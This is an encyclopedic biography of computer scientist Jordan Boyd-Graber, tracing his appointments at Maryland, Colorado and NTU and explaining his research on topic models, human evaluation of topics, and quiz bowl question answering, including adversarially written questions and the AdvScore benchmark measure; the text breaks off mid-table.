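# Jordan Boyd-Graber: a career in topic models and question answering

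## Where did Boyd-Graber study and work, and where is he now?

Jordan Boyd-Graber is an American computer scientist who studies how people and language software can understand, test and help each other. In 2026 he moved from the University of Maryland to Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore, where he is a full professor. His field is natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that gets computers to handle human language. He wrote his doctoral thesis on topic models, statistical models that find recurring themes in a collection of documents without being given the themes in advance. Later he turned to question answering (QA), the task of getting computers to correctly answer questions asked in ordinary language. Much of that work grew out of quiz bowl, a team quiz in which each question's clues run from obscure to easy and players may interrupt as soon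 as they think they know the answer.

### Caltech, Berlin and Princeton

Boyd-Graber graduated from the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in 2004 with two bachelor's degrees, in computer science and history. Several of the student jobs on his CV called for some of both. In 2002 he was an intern at the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences in Berlin, where he worked on the *Digitales Wörterbuch der Deutschen Sprache*, a digital dictionary of German. The earliest journal article he lists, written with Alexander Geyken and published in 2003, is about automatically classifying multi-word expressions in print dictionaries. In 2003–2004 he was a newsprint researcher and programmer at Caltech's Einstein Papers Project, which edits and publishes Albert Einstein's papers. He also tutored at the campus writing centre for three years, and in 2004 he worked as a digital humanities programmer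 at the University of California, Los Angeles.

He then went to Princeton, where he earned a master's degree in 2007 and a PhD in computer science in 2010, under David Blei. In 2007 he interned on Google Books in New York, his first job at Google, and in 2007–2008 he was a writing fellow at the Princeton Writing Center.

Boyd-Graber probably received his doctorate in 2010, the year given in both his CV and his profile at Maryland's College of Information. NTU gives 2009, probably because he had already started his next job that year.

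### First years at Maryland

That job was a postdoctoral position at Maryland with Philip Resnik, a professor of linguistics who works on NLP. According to a biography on the lecture site VideoLectures, *Jordan Boyd-Graber*, the two worked on multilingual sentiment analysis, which uses software to judge the attitudes expressed in texts in more than one language. In a footnote in his CV, he says he supplied nearly all the text and every scientific idea in the grant proposal for a $350,000 project that the National Science Foundation (NSF) funded from September 2009. As a postdoc he could not be its principal investigator, the person formally in charge of a grant, so he took on that role only after the award.

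In 2010 he became an assistant professor in Maryland's College of Information Studies (the iSchool), now called the College of Information. He was also in the Computational Linguistics and Information Processing (CLIP) Lab from 2011 to 2014, according to *Jordan Boyd-Graber*, an older staff page from the University of Maryland Institute for Advanced Computer Studies (UMIACS). The lab is part of UMIACS, a research institute that several departments share.

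Boyd-Graber's titles are hard to understand without knowing how Maryland divides up a post. A professor normally has one tenure home, the department or college that holds the permanent position and decides on promotion. Many researchers also have an appointment in UMIACS, which brings them together with people from other departments who work on similar problems. Some have an affiliate or courtesy title in a further department, without being full members of it. The staff list in the CLIP Lab's *People* shows most of these combinations. Resnik is a professor in linguistics and UMIACS and an affiliate in computer science. Wei Ai belongs to the College of Information and UMIACS, and Louiqa Raschid to UMIACS and the business school. A computational linguist at Maryland can therefore hold a post in almost any faculty, and Boyd-Graber's post changed faculties between his first stay and his second.

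The biggest thing Boyd-Graber started during his first stay was an undergraduate degree. The iSchool taught only graduate students at the time, and he chaired its undergraduate education committee from 2011 to 2013. In his 2022 *Statement on Academic Leadership and Service*, he recalled drafting the proposal for a bachelor's degree in information science, planning the courses, working out transfer agreements with local community colleges, and taking the plan through review by the college, the provost and the state. Persuading colleagues was harder, because some feared that undergraduates would distract the college from graduate programmes that were already doing well. He won over the holdouts in part with a topic model analysis.

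He left Maryland in 2014, before the degree opened. Susan Winter, Vedat Diker and others put it into practice, and he concedes that their part was probably harder. The Diamondback, Maryland's student newspaper, reported that the state university system's Board of Regents approved the programme unanimously and that it would begin with four of its ten core courses. The iSchool announced the degree, its first for undergraduates, in February 2016 (*UMD's iSchool to Offer Undergraduate Program Beginning Fall 2016*, 2016).

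Enrolment in the information science degree rose ninefold in three years, to 850 students, and the college added thirteen tenure-track faculty, according to Novak's *Major Gains* (2019). Boyd-Graber gives a figure of 958 majors in under five years. By the 2021–22 academic year, information science was one of Maryland's five largest undergraduate majors, according to Maryland Today's *UMD Recognized as Top Producer of Computer Science, Information Science Bachelor's Degrees*. That article dates the launch to 2018, which cannot be right, because the degree was announced in 2016 and Novak described it as three years old in 2019. The University of Maryland College of Information still offers the degree and, in *Bachelor of Science in Information Science at College Park (InfoSci)*, still calls it the university's fastest-growing undergraduate programme.

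### Colorado, and tenure that never took effect

From 2014 to 2017, Boyd-Graber was an assistant professor of computer science at the University of Colorado Boulder. He taught machine learning to as many as 104 students at a time. He also designed an undergraduate course on data science algorithms, which he first taught to 100 students without teaching assistants. He served on hiring committees and led the recruitment of the computer scientist Raf Frongillo.

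When Boyd-Graber left Maryland, his colleague Leah Findlater took charge of an NSF grant they held together, so that Maryland could pass part of the money to Colorado. After Findlater left for the University of Washington and Boyd-Graber returned to Maryland, he took charge of the grant again.

Sources disagree on whether he had tenure, a permanent appointment given after a trial period, at Colorado. The University of Maryland College of Information describes him in its profile, *Jordan Boyd-Graber*, as a former assistant professor at Colorado, with "tenure granted in 2017". In his CV, he lists himself as an associate professor there in 2017 but notes that Colorado announced his tenure that year and he resigned before it took effect.

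His version is more believable because it is more precise, makes his record look slightly less impressive, and includes a note linked to Colorado's own tenure list from June 2017. The dates also fit, since he taught a Colorado course in spring 2017 and a Maryland course that autumn. The college probably mistook the announcement of tenure for tenure itself. He may have held the title of associate professor at Colorado just as briefly, because he attaches the note to that title and the college's profile lists only the assistant professorship.

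### Maryland again, with a year in Zürich

Maryland hired him back in 2017 as an associate professor. This time his tenure home was the Department of Computer Science, and he also had appointments in UMIACS, the Language Science Center and the iSchool. In 2022 he reduced his iSchool position to a courtesy appointment. An earlier version of his CV gives his title there as associate professor from 2017 to 2022 and affiliate professor after that, and the college also lists him as an affiliate. In spring 2018 he taught fifty undergraduates at the iSchool in Data Science Methods, a course he had developed.

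According to his CV, Boyd-Graber became a full professor in 2024. This is consistent with a June 2024 item announcing 25 faculty promotions, which appears on the UMD College of Computer, Mathematical, and Natural Sciences' page of articles about him.

In between, he spent 2019–2020 on sabbatical from Maryland as a visiting research scientist at Google in Zürich. He gives these dates himself, and they fit his teaching record, which shows no courses between spring 2019 and autumn 2020.

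The sabbatical interrupted his time as director of the CLIP Lab, and he gives different dates for the directorship. In his 2022 statement he lists 2018–2022 with a pause for Zürich, but in his CV he lists 2017–2018 and 2021–2022, which leaves a gap much longer than the sabbatical.

As the lab's director, Boyd-Graber had to get ten tenure-track professors to agree on matters that ranged, as he put it, "from printer placement to student discipline". He also oversaw an expensive change of equipment. When he took over, the lab ran its own cluster, mostly of machines with ordinary processors. By the end, it shared a cluster with other research groups that had the graphics processors (GPUs) researchers use to train neural networks. He had to lobby for money for the change, coordinate purchases across individual professors' grants, and then teach students to use the new machines. The pandemic happened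 in the middle of this work.

He also worked on hiring, as he had at Colorado. He led the recruitment of Rachel Rudinger, an NLP researcher in computer science who has since written many papers with him. For two years he served on a search committee for a joint position in the iSchool and the journalism school. The first year's search failed, and Naeemul Hassan was appointed after the second.

His last large project at Maryland was another degree, a Bachelor of Science in artificial intelligence. He chaired the committee that developed it, and he describes it in his CV as his own proposal for a curriculum that teaches the mathematics and programming behind AI alongside its legal, ethical and social context. In March 2026 the University of Maryland (2026) asked the state's higher education commission to approve the degree.

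In its application, Maryland justifies a separate AI degree by pointing out that its roughly 4,000 computer science majors do not have to take ethics and typically reach AI only in upper-level courses, after many prerequisites. The new degree starts with a one-credit seminar called The Current AI Moment and requires one course in AI ethics and another on designing fair systems. Students also choose an introductory "sampler" on AI and the law, AI and food, or AI and creativity. The university expects 500 to 700 of its existing computer science majors to switch to the programme, and it assumes no extra tuition income.

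No one has enrolled yet. In June, the university's news site, Maryland Today (2026), gave autumn 2027 as the start. This degree is separate from the Bachelor of Arts in human-centred AI, which belongs to the College of Arts and Humanities and which Maryland Today (2026) listed in September among that term's new programmes. Boyd-Graber's committee worked on the science degree. His CV calls the degree his committee worked on CSAI, and all the new courses in the science degree's application have that prefix. He will probably not teach in it, since he is moving to Singapore and the application does not list him among the people the university expects to teach the courses regularly.

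### Singapore

NTU Singapore's *New Faculty at CCDS* page lists him as a professor who joined its College of Computing and Data Science in 2026. The university's *AI Faculty* lists him under his legal name, Jordan Boyd-Graber Ying, as Professor of Natural Language Processing and Human–AI Collaboration. Neither NTU nor his CV gives the month he joined. The last Maryland course he lists is an undergraduate NLP class of 96 students in autumn 2025, the same year he gave an invited talk at NTU.

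Only some of Maryland's web pages reflect Boyd-Graber's move to NTU. The CLIP Lab now lists him among its emeritus and associated faculty and notes that he is at NTU, but the College of Information still describes him as a current professor of computer science. His own short CV is also out of date. In it, he gives an office address in Singapore but lists his Maryland professorship as current and does not include NTU among his positions. In his full CV, he lists the Maryland post as ending in 2026.

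UMIACS's current profile, *Jordan Boyd-Graber*, describes his current position most accurately. He has joined NTU but "remains active at UMD, supporting his graduate students". His CV lists twelve current doctoral students whom he supervises alone or with a colleague, all in Maryland's computer science department. He has said that at NTU he would like to start working on NLP for rarer languages and to study how people and computers can work together on legal or scientific problems.

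## What did he contribute to topic models?

Boyd-Graber's most useful contribution to topic models was probably a way of testing them. In 2009 he and his colleagues asked people whether the topics made sense, and found that models with better statistical scores did not necessarily have more understandable topics. Around the same time he was writing a thesis on how to give topic models some knowledge of language. Both projects started from latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), the standard topic model, which his supervisor David Blei had helped invent.

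### How LDA works

Blei developed LDA with Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan at the University of California, Berkeley, before Boyd-Graber arrived at Princeton in 2004. *Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (Blei, Ng and Jordan, 2003) presents LDA as a way to fix problems with an earlier model, probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI). pLSI also describes each document as a mixture of topics, but it stores separate topic proportions for each training document. The number of parameters therefore grows with the collection, which makes the model likely to fit quirks of those documents. It also has no natural way to assign a probability to a new document. LDA instead treats the proportions as a random draw from one distribution that all the documents share.

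A topic in LDA is a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. A business topic gives high probabilities to "sell" and "market" and a low one to "film". The model includes an imaginary account of how someone could have produced each document:

1. Draw the document's topic proportions: θ ~ Dirichlet(α).
2. For each word position n, draw a topic: zₙ ~ Multinomial(θ).
3. Draw the word from that topic: wₙ ~ p(w | zₙ, β), where β holds the word probabilities of all the topics.

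The Dirichlet distribution in the first step produces sets of proportions that add up to one. When α is small, most documents get only a few topics.

For example, a model might have two topics, finance and cooking, with "stock" having a probability of 0.5 in the finance topic and 0.2 in the cooking topic. Suppose the first step makes a document 20% finance and 80% cooking. For four word positions, the second step might then choose the topics cooking, cooking, finance and cooking, and the third step might choose the words "soup", "broth", "stock" and "stock". A reader sees only the four words and can't see that the two appearances of "stock" came from different topics.

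To analyse real documents, a computer has to work backwards from the words to the hidden topics. The joint probability of everything in one document is

p(θ, z, w | α, β) = p(θ | α) × ∏ₙ p(zₙ | θ) p(wₙ | zₙ, β)

and the task is to find which hidden values best explain the words. If the proportions in the toy document were known, the chance that a given "stock" came from cooking would be (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5), or about 62%. In a document split evenly between the two topics, it would be only 29%. "Soup" and "broth" make the cooking reading of "stock" more likely because they raise the estimated share of cooking in the document.

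In practice the topics and proportions are unknown too, and an exact calculation is not feasible. Blei and colleagues used variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution as closely as possible to the true one. Another common method, Gibbs sampling, gives every word a random topic, then redraws the topics one word at a time, based on the topics of all the other words. A topic is more likely to be chosen if it is already common in the document and accounts for many appearances of that word. People choose names like "cooking" for the topics after reading the word lists.

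### Word senses, two languages and grammar

LDA looks only at which words a document contains and how often. In his thesis, *Linguistic Extensions of Topic Models*, Boyd-Graber (2010) showed what this loses, using the opening of Dr. Seuss's *One Fish, Two Fish, Red Fish, Blue Fish*. Half of the sixteen words are "fish", so the counts make the subject clear, but they don't show that the other eight words each describe a fish. LDA also uses no information about meaning that would connect "red" with "blue" rather than with "marzipan", or "fish" with the German "Fisch".

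He started with word meanings. *A Topic Model for Word Sense Disambiguation* (Boyd-Graber, Blei and Zhu, 2007) combines LDA with WordNet, an electronic dictionary that groups words by meaning and links general nouns to more specific ones. In this model, a topic is a set of probabilities for walking through WordNet. Each walk starts at "entity" and follows branches until it reaches a word. "Colt" lies at the end of two paths, one through animals and one through firearms. If "six-shooter" appears in the same document, the firearm path becomes more likely, so the model can estimate which sense of "colt" the writer meant.

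In SemCor, a collection of texts in which people had labelled word senses by hand, walks based on single sentences or documents picked the right sense 26% to 30% of the time. Adding topics improved accuracy, with little further gain after about sixteen. A model with 32 topics scored 40.5% on Senseval-2 and 30.3% on Senseval-3, two standard tests. Boyd-Graber acknowledged that this was well behind the best methods, one of which used grammatical information and reached 48% in a similar evaluation on SemCor. His model did especially poorly on words like "man" that have many senses and appear in documents about almost anything.

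Because this model separates meanings from words, he could attach German words to the same structure and find topics across both languages. But many languages have an incomplete WordNet or none. In 2009 he and Blei published *Multilingual Topic Models for Unaligned Text*, which presents a model that does not need WordNet. The documents must cover similar subjects but do not have to be translations of each other. A topic in this model is a distribution over pairs of words, such as "Hund" and "hound". The program alternates between estimating topics from the current pairs and choosing better pairs based on those topics. Unpaired words come from a general distribution for their language.

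To test it, he used 2,038 Wikipedia titles with articles in both English and German and checked whether the two articles on a subject had similar topics. Every version of the model matched these loosely related articles better than LDA restricted to words spelled the same in both languages. On proceedings of the European Parliament, which are direct translations, that much simpler method did very well. The new model did not produce a reliable dictionary, and it matched "earth" with "Stickstoff" (nitrogen), for example. It was no better at translating words than the hints it started with, such as similar spellings, and without hints it found almost no correct pairs.

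The third addition was grammar, in work he and Blei first published in 2008. A longer version, *Syntactic Topic Models* (Boyd-Graber and Blei, 2010), gives the example of a travel brochure with the sentence "Next weekend, you could be relaxing in ___." A noun such as "bed" would fit the grammar, and a travel word such as "sailed" would fit the subject of the document, but "Bermuda" fits both.

Their model needs sentences that a person or program has already parsed into trees showing which word depends on which. It then chooses a word's topic by multiplying two sets of weights and rescaling them to add up to one:

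p(topic k) ∝ θₖ × πₖ

Here θ holds the document's topic weights, and π holds the weights that the parent word's topic gives to topics for the words below it. Suppose a brochure gives weights of 0.5 to travel nouns, 0.4 to travel verbs and 0.1 to household nouns, while the topic of the preposition "in" gives the same three topics 0.45, 0.1 and 0.45. The products are 0.225, 0.04 and 0.045, so travel nouns get 73% of the probability. An earlier model used either the grammar or the document's theme for each word, but multiplying the weights requires a topic to suit both.

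On a collection of hand-parsed sentences, this model predicted the words of unseen documents better overall than a model with only topics or only grammar. It did better than the grammar-only model on nouns and the topic-only model on verbs. *Does Syntax Matter?* (2026) discusses it as one of the earlier attempts to bring grammar into topic models. Boyd-Graber did not combine this model with his model of word senses in the thesis, even though a lack of grammatical context was one of the word-sense model's main weaknesses. None of his three extensions replaced plain LDA, which his own group still used as its standard of comparison in 2025.

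### Reading Tea Leaves

In 2009, researchers often judged topic models by held-out likelihood, the probability a trained model gives to the words in documents it has not seen. This is a reasonable test of prediction, but many people use topic models because they want to read the topics. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) designed two tasks to measure whether people could understand the topics.

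In the word-intrusion task, a rater sees six words in random order and has to pick the one that does not belong. Five are the most probable words in a topic. The sixth, the intruder, has a low probability in that topic but a high one in another, so that it does not stand out just for being rare. Most people can find the intruder in "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow". If a topic is a jumble, they have to guess. The score, model precision, is the share of raters who find the real intruder:

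precision = (number of raters who pick the intruder) / (number of raters)

If six of eight raters spot "apple", precision is 0.75. One weak topic in the study included "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight raters chose "taxis", which was one of the topic's top words, so precision was at most 0.125.

The topic-intrusion task tests whether the model has matched topics to documents sensibly. Raters read a document's title and first few sentences, then see four topics, each represented by eight words. Three are the document's most probable topics according to the model, and the fourth is an intruder with a low probability. For each rater, the score is

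log(θ of the real intruder) − log(θ of the topic the rater chose)

and the final score, called topic log odds, is the average over all raters. A rater who finds the intruder scores zero. If the intruder's share of the document is 0.01 and a rater instead picks a topic with a share of 0.30, that rater scores about −3.4. With six correct raters and two who make this mistake, the average is −0.85. Wikipedia's article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, scored well because its subject is so specific. The article "Book" scored badly because it covers history, science and commerce.

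The researchers compared pLSI, LDA and the correlated topic model (CTM), a variant of LDA that allows some topics to occur together more often than others. They trained each with 50, 100 and 150 topics on 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, setting aside a fifth of the documents to test prediction. They removed proper nouns because early tests had required too much general knowledge. The raters were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each job consisted of ten tasks and paid 7 to 15 cents, and eight workers did each one.

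Each cell in the table gives the two statistical scores. The first is the average log likelihood of the held-out words, where closer to zero is better. The second is the average rank the model gave to the words that actually appeared, where lower is better.

| Collection | Topics | LDA | CTM | pLSI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| *New York Times* | 50 | −7.321 / 784 | −7.334 / 789 | −7.338 / 796 |
| *New York Times* | 100 | −7.276 / 778 | −7.265 / 762 | −7.283 / 785 |
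| *New York Times* | 150 | −7.248 / 777 | −7.247 / 756 | −7.238 / 770 |
| Wikipedia | 50 | −7.526 / 962 | −7.533 / 937 | −7.538 / 976 |
| Wikipedia | 100 | −7.463 / 936 | −7.439 / 880 | −7.475 / 952 |
| Wikipedia | 150 | −7.427 / 930 | −7.387 / 852 | −7.436 / 945 |

CTM had the best rank in five of the six comparisons and the best likelihood in three, but it did worst with the human raters. LDA usually had the highest precision on word intrusion, and both LDA and pLSI generally beat CTM on topic intrusion. Models with higher likelihood tended to have lower precision.

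These results show that researchers cannot assume the model with the best likelihood has the clearest topics. They do not prove that better prediction makes topics harder to understand. The study covered only three models, and on topic intrusion LDA and pLSI scored about the same however many topics they had. The word-intrusion task may also have put CTM at a disadvantage, because an intruder could come from a closely related topic and so fit in with the other words. Chang and colleagues suggested bringing human judgments into the training of models and finding an automatic measure that could stand in for human raters, and Boyd-Graber went on to work on both.

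### Letting users correct the topics

In *Interactive Topic Modeling* (2011), Yuening Hu, Boyd-Graber and Brianna Satinoff let users fix confusing topics by specifying that certain words belong together. The program changes its prior assumptions so that those words tend to share topics, discards some of its earlier topic assignments, and resumes Gibbs sampling. The user does not have to start again and lose the good topics. A longer version of the paper followed in 2014.

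Boyd-Graber, Hu and David Mimno later wrote a book, *Applications of Topic Models* (2017), which surveys how people use these models in areas such as history, literature and social science.

### Automatic scores and large language models

Meanwhile, researchers had settled on an automatic measure called coherence, which scores a topic by how often its top words occur together in a reference collection. It is much cheaper than paying raters. Newer topic models built on neural networks had higher coherence scores than older ones, but researchers had developed the measure for the older models and had not checked it against human judgments of the new ones.

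In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021), Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, including Boyd-Graber, tested whether coherence, an automatic score, agrees with human judgments of topics. They compared one older model with two leading neural ones on two datasets, using coherence, human ratings of topics and the word-intrusion task from 2009. Coherence scores favored some models over others where the human tests did not. Some of the apparent progress in topic models may therefore have been only an improvement in the automatic score.

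By 2025, researchers could instead have a large language model (LLM) read the documents and describe the topics. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help*, Li, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025), including Boyd-Graber, tested whether this helps people learn about a collection. They gave each of 120 people one of four tools. One was LDA, and two others, TopicGPT and LLooM, use LLMs to generate topics without human help. The fourth, the team's own BASS, continues the interactive approach. An LLM suggests labels for selected documents, the user accepts or changes them, and a classifier applies the labels to the rest.

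Half of the participants worked with summaries of bills from the US Congress and half with 2,000 LLM-generated summaries of imaginary science fiction stories. Participants answered questions that required information from several documents, first from their own knowledge and then with the tool. Other people compared the answers in pairs without knowing which tool had produced each one.

Answers generally improved with every tool, and automatic measures showed few significant differences between the tools. But human judges liked answers from BASS users best on both collections, and on the bills they preferred answers from all three LLM-based tools to those from LDA. TopicGPT did badly on the science fiction, producing one broad topic, "Science and Technology", and three vague subtopics.

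The bills were probably too easy a test for LLMs. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to list topics for the bills without showing it any of them, over 95% of its topics matched the official categories. For the science fiction, none of its topics matched. LDA also did well at grouping documents. On the adjusted Rand index, which compares a tool's groups with the correct ones and is 1 for a perfect match, the scores on the bills were 0.45 for BASS, 0.27 for LDA, 0.23 for TopicGPT and 0.16 for LLooM. On the science fiction, BASS and LDA tied at 0.18.

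BASS takes more work because users have to label around 50 documents. That effort seems worthwhile mainly for difficult collections, since users accepted 93% of the LLM's suggestions on the bills but only 62% on the science fiction. Li and colleagues concluded that LLMs could not yet replace traditional topic models. That conclusion was fair given their results, but they tested GPT-4 and other models that are now old, and current ones may well produce better topics without help.

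LLMs may also be able to do the raters' job. *ProxAnn* (Hoyle and Boyd-Graber, 2025) describes a test closer to how people use topic models. Annotators look at documents that a model has grouped, decide what they have in common, and then judge whether other documents belong in the group. The researchers collected answers from crowdworkers on two datasets and gave the same task to LLMs. The best LLMs were statistically indistinguishable from a human annotator, which makes them reasonable candidates for the automatic substitute that the 2009 paper proposed.

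## How did quiz bowl become his research, and what has he concluded from it?

Boyd-Graber played quiz bowl for years before he thought of studying it. Since about 2012 he has used the game to compare people with computers. His main conclusion is that a fair test of question answering needs skilled people to write the questions and to answer the same ones the computers answer. He had taken a similar view of topic models in *Reading Tea Leaves*, which used human raters to test them.

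### From player to researcher

Boyd-Graber played quiz bowl for Caltech from 2001 to 2004 and for Princeton from 2005 to 2007, according to QBWiki, an online encyclopedia of the game. He later advised the student teams at Colorado and Maryland. In September 2018 he was a contestant on the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*, after two failed attempts to get on the show. He suspected that the producers became interested when he mentioned his quiz-playing computer, according to Levin's *What Is … a Research-Inspired Route to “Jeopardy!”?* (2018).

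*Jeopardy!* had also given him the idea for the research. He had kept trivia and work apart until 2011, when he watched IBM's computer system Watson beat two of the show's greatest champions, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter. "I didn't realize you could do this as research," he told Levin.

He thinks quiz bowl is a better contest between people and computers than *Jeopardy!*. *Jeopardy!* contestants must wait until the host finishes the clue and a light comes on, so reflexes matter a lot. Quiz bowl players can buzz in the middle of a question, so the one who needs the fewest clues usually answers first.

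### What an interruption measures

A quiz bowl match alternates between tossups, which any player may interrupt, and bonuses, which go only to the team that got the tossup right. A correct tossup earns ten points, a wrong interruption loses five, and a bonus has three parts worth ten points each (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026, *AI, Take the Wheel*). A team gets one try at each tossup, so after a wrong buzz its opponents can hear the rest of the question without having to race to answer.

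If a player has a probability p of being right, the average gain from buzzing is

10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5

which is positive when p is above one-third. A player who is 50% sure gains 2.5 points on average. If one more clue would make that player 90% sure, a later buzz would be worth 8.5 points, but an opponent might answer first. With a 40% chance of that, waiting is worth 0.6 × 8.5 = 5.1 points to the player. With an 80% chance, it is worth only 1.7, less than buzzing now. A full calculation would also count the opponent's points and the bonus. If a team expects 15 points from the bonus, for example, the break-even probability falls from one-third to one-sixth.

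Players therefore need a good idea of how likely they are to be right. This is calibration, the match between an answerer's confidence and its accuracy. Most QA tests give a computer the whole question and mark one answer, while a tossup tests both knowledge and calibration with each clue.

### QANTA and its matches

Boyd-Graber's first paper on the game was *Besting the Quiz Master* (2012), with Brianna Satinoff, He He and Hal Daumé III. They gave players a website to practise on and recorded where in each question people buzzed. They then used these records to train a program to decide when to answer.

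In 2014 he, Mohit Iyyer and colleagues published *A Neural Network for Factoid Question Answering over Paragraphs*, which described a program called QANTA. The name originally stood for "Question Answering Neural Network with Trans-Sentential Averaging" and now stands for "Question Answering is Not a Trivial Activity". The program worked out the grammatical structure of each sentence in a question and represented every word as a list of numbers. It combined these lists along the grammatical links to get one list per sentence, then averaged the sentence lists to choose an answer. It did better than several simpler methods, and when combined with text search it rivalled the best human players.

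By 2015 QANTA produced a large pool of guesses, then decided whether it had enough information to buzz. The team had trained it on the Wikipedia page for every answer to a past quiz bowl question. Before the match against Jennings, they were adding all the pages linked to those answers, according to the University of Colorado Boulder (2015).

QANTA first played in public on 30 May 2015, against four top-ranked players at the national high school championship in Chicago. The match ended in a 200–200 tie, according to the University of Maryland's *Computer Quiz Bowl System Ties with Team of Top-Ranked Humans* (2015). QANTA was ahead going into the last question.

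On 2 October 2015, in Seattle, the question-answering system beat Jennings, who holds the record for the longest winning streak on *Jeopardy!*. "I'm used to losing to computers in front of a crowd," Jennings said. UMIACS's *Computerized Question-Answering System Built by UMD, UC Boulder Bests "Jeopardy!" Champion* (2015) and The Diamondback give the score as 300–160, but the University of Colorado Boulder's *Quiz Bowl robot wins match with Jeopardy champ* gives 300–165.

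QANTA played again in Dallas in 2016. It beat a volunteer team 260–215 in Atlanta in 2017, according to UMIACS's *UMD Computerized System Beats Human Quiz Bowl Team at Atlanta Exhibition* (2017).

These were short exhibition matches, and two of the three known scores were close. Jennings lost heavily, but he was playing a team game alone. The questions also suited computers, because people had written them with only human players in mind.

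### Questions written to fool the computer

In 2018 Boyd-Graber told Levin that computers were "just good memorizers". QANTA had learned from old questions that the name Ignaz Pleyel often goes with the composer Johannes Brahms, so it could answer "Brahms" when the name came up. If a writer replaced the name with "a 19th-century pianist and composer", QANTA would fail. Boyd-Graber's description was fair for the quiz systems of the time but doesn't fit today's AI well.

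In *Trick Me If You Can* (2018), Wallace, Rodriguez, Boyd-Graber and colleagues used this weakness to collect adversarial questions, which people can answer but computers cannot. Quiz bowl writers typed their questions into a program that showed the computer's top five guesses and highlighted the words that had most influenced it. If the top guess was right, the program also showed how early in the question the computer had found it.

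For example, a writer might begin a question about Brahms by mentioning Karl Ferdinand Pohl. The computer answers correctly at once, and the writer notices that Pohl's name is on Brahms's Wikipedia page. After the writer replaces the name with "the archivist of the Vienna Musikverein", the computer guesses Chopin. Later the title "Variations on a Theme by Haydn" gives the answer away, so the writer translates it into German.

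In this way 115 writers produced 1,213 questions, 807 of them aimed at a text-search program and 406 at a neural network. To check that the questions were fair, the researchers mixed sixty of them with sixty from a high school championship and read them to experienced players. The players got 89.7% of the adversarial questions right and 84.2% of the ordinary ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They also buzzed earlier on the adversarial questions, with 41.6% of the question still unread, compared with 28.3% for the ordinary ones.

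Computers did much worse. One neural network that the writers had not targeted correctly answered 54.1% of complete ordinary questions but only 32.4% of those aimed at the text-search program. The writers had therefore found weaknesses that several systems shared. Questions aimed at a neural network were less useful, because they lowered the accuracy of other neural networks but barely affected text search.

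In a sample of 100 questions, the most common trick was to paraphrase a familiar clue (38%). Others used clues that were new to the computer (26%) or required several steps of reasoning (25%). One question required adding 150 to the number of Spartans at Thermopylae. The answer is 450, but the computer answered "Battle of Thermopylae".

The difference was also clear in live play. In 2017 a stronger system from the Japanese company Studio Ousia beat a team of experts 475–200 on ordinary questions. On adversarial questions, a human team of similar strength beat it 300–30. Seven more human teams, some of them high school players, then faced computers on over 400 questions aimed at the neural network and won every match. These were probably the matches in the University of Maryland's *Human-Computer Question Answering Competition at UMD* (2018), which took place on 15 December.

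### Datasets as tournaments

In *What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds* (2019), Boyd-Graber and Benjamin Börschinger argue more broadly that a QA dataset should meet the standards of a good trivia tournament, which is fun and fair and reliably picks out the best players. The paper appeared at the 2020 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main learned society of NLP, while Boyd-Graber was at Google.

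This means questions should make clear what sort of answer they call for. People who build a dataset should have a policy for ambiguous questions and for answers with more than one correct form. They should also try the task themselves, which is a good way to find bad questions.

Above all, the questions should separate good systems from better ones. Suppose a dataset has 100 questions, and every system gets the same 60 right and the same 30 wrong. Only the other ten affect the ranking, so a couple of mistakes in the answer key could change the winner. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger recommend using as many questions as possible that are hard but not impossible for current systems. They also suggest working with trivia writers, who already write questions, instead of low-paid crowdworkers.

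They acknowledge that some readers will not accept quiz bowl as the best framework and that trivia players themselves disagree about it. An obvious objection is that people who use a search engine want information and rarely ask questions that sound like quiz bowl. Boyd-Graber and Pedro Rodriguez addressed this difference in *Evaluation Paradigms in Question Answering* (2021), arguing that computer scientists had concentrated on questions people ask to learn something and should pay more attention to questions people ask to test intelligence.

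According to Boyd-Graber's publication list at UMIACS, he and his colleagues rewrote trivia questions in 2024 to resemble search queries. Systems trained on the rewritten questions did almost as well on real queries as systems trained on real queries. This is good evidence that trivia is useful for training systems to answer everyday questions, but a system's quiz bowl score could still be a poor measure of how well it serves ordinary users.

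### Do hard questions stay hard?

Adversarial questions don't stay hard for long, and a dataset that once exposed computers' weaknesses can become an easy test without anyone noticing. Sung, Fleisig and colleagues noted in *GRACE* (2025) that GPT-4 answered 80% of the *Trick Me* questions correctly after only 60% of the clues.

Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, designed a measure called AdvScore to track this. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the skill of each answerer and the difficulty of each question together. The probability of a correct answer is

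p = σ(γ(β − θ))

where β is the answerer's skill, θ is the question's difficulty, and γ is how sharply the question separates strong answerers from weak ones. The function σ turns any number into a probability. When skill equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. The score for a question is then

AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

Here μ is a skilled human's probability of answering correctly minus a skilled model's. The penalty δ is larger when expert humans differ in how likely they are to answer correctly, which can mean the question is ambiguous. The bonus κ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the question reveals about skill. If the human's probability is 0.73 and the model's is 0.38, μ is 0.35. With δ at 0.08 and κ at 0.9, the score is about 0.62. A negative score means the question is easier for models than for people.

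The researchers applied AdvScore to four datasets, using 9,347 human responses and the answers of ten models released from 2020 to 2024.

| Dataset | Content | μ | AdvScore |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| AdvQA | New questions by expert trivia writers | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | The *Trick Me If You Can* questions | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | Claims to judge true or false | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | General knowledge questions in two steps | −0.12 | −0.21 |

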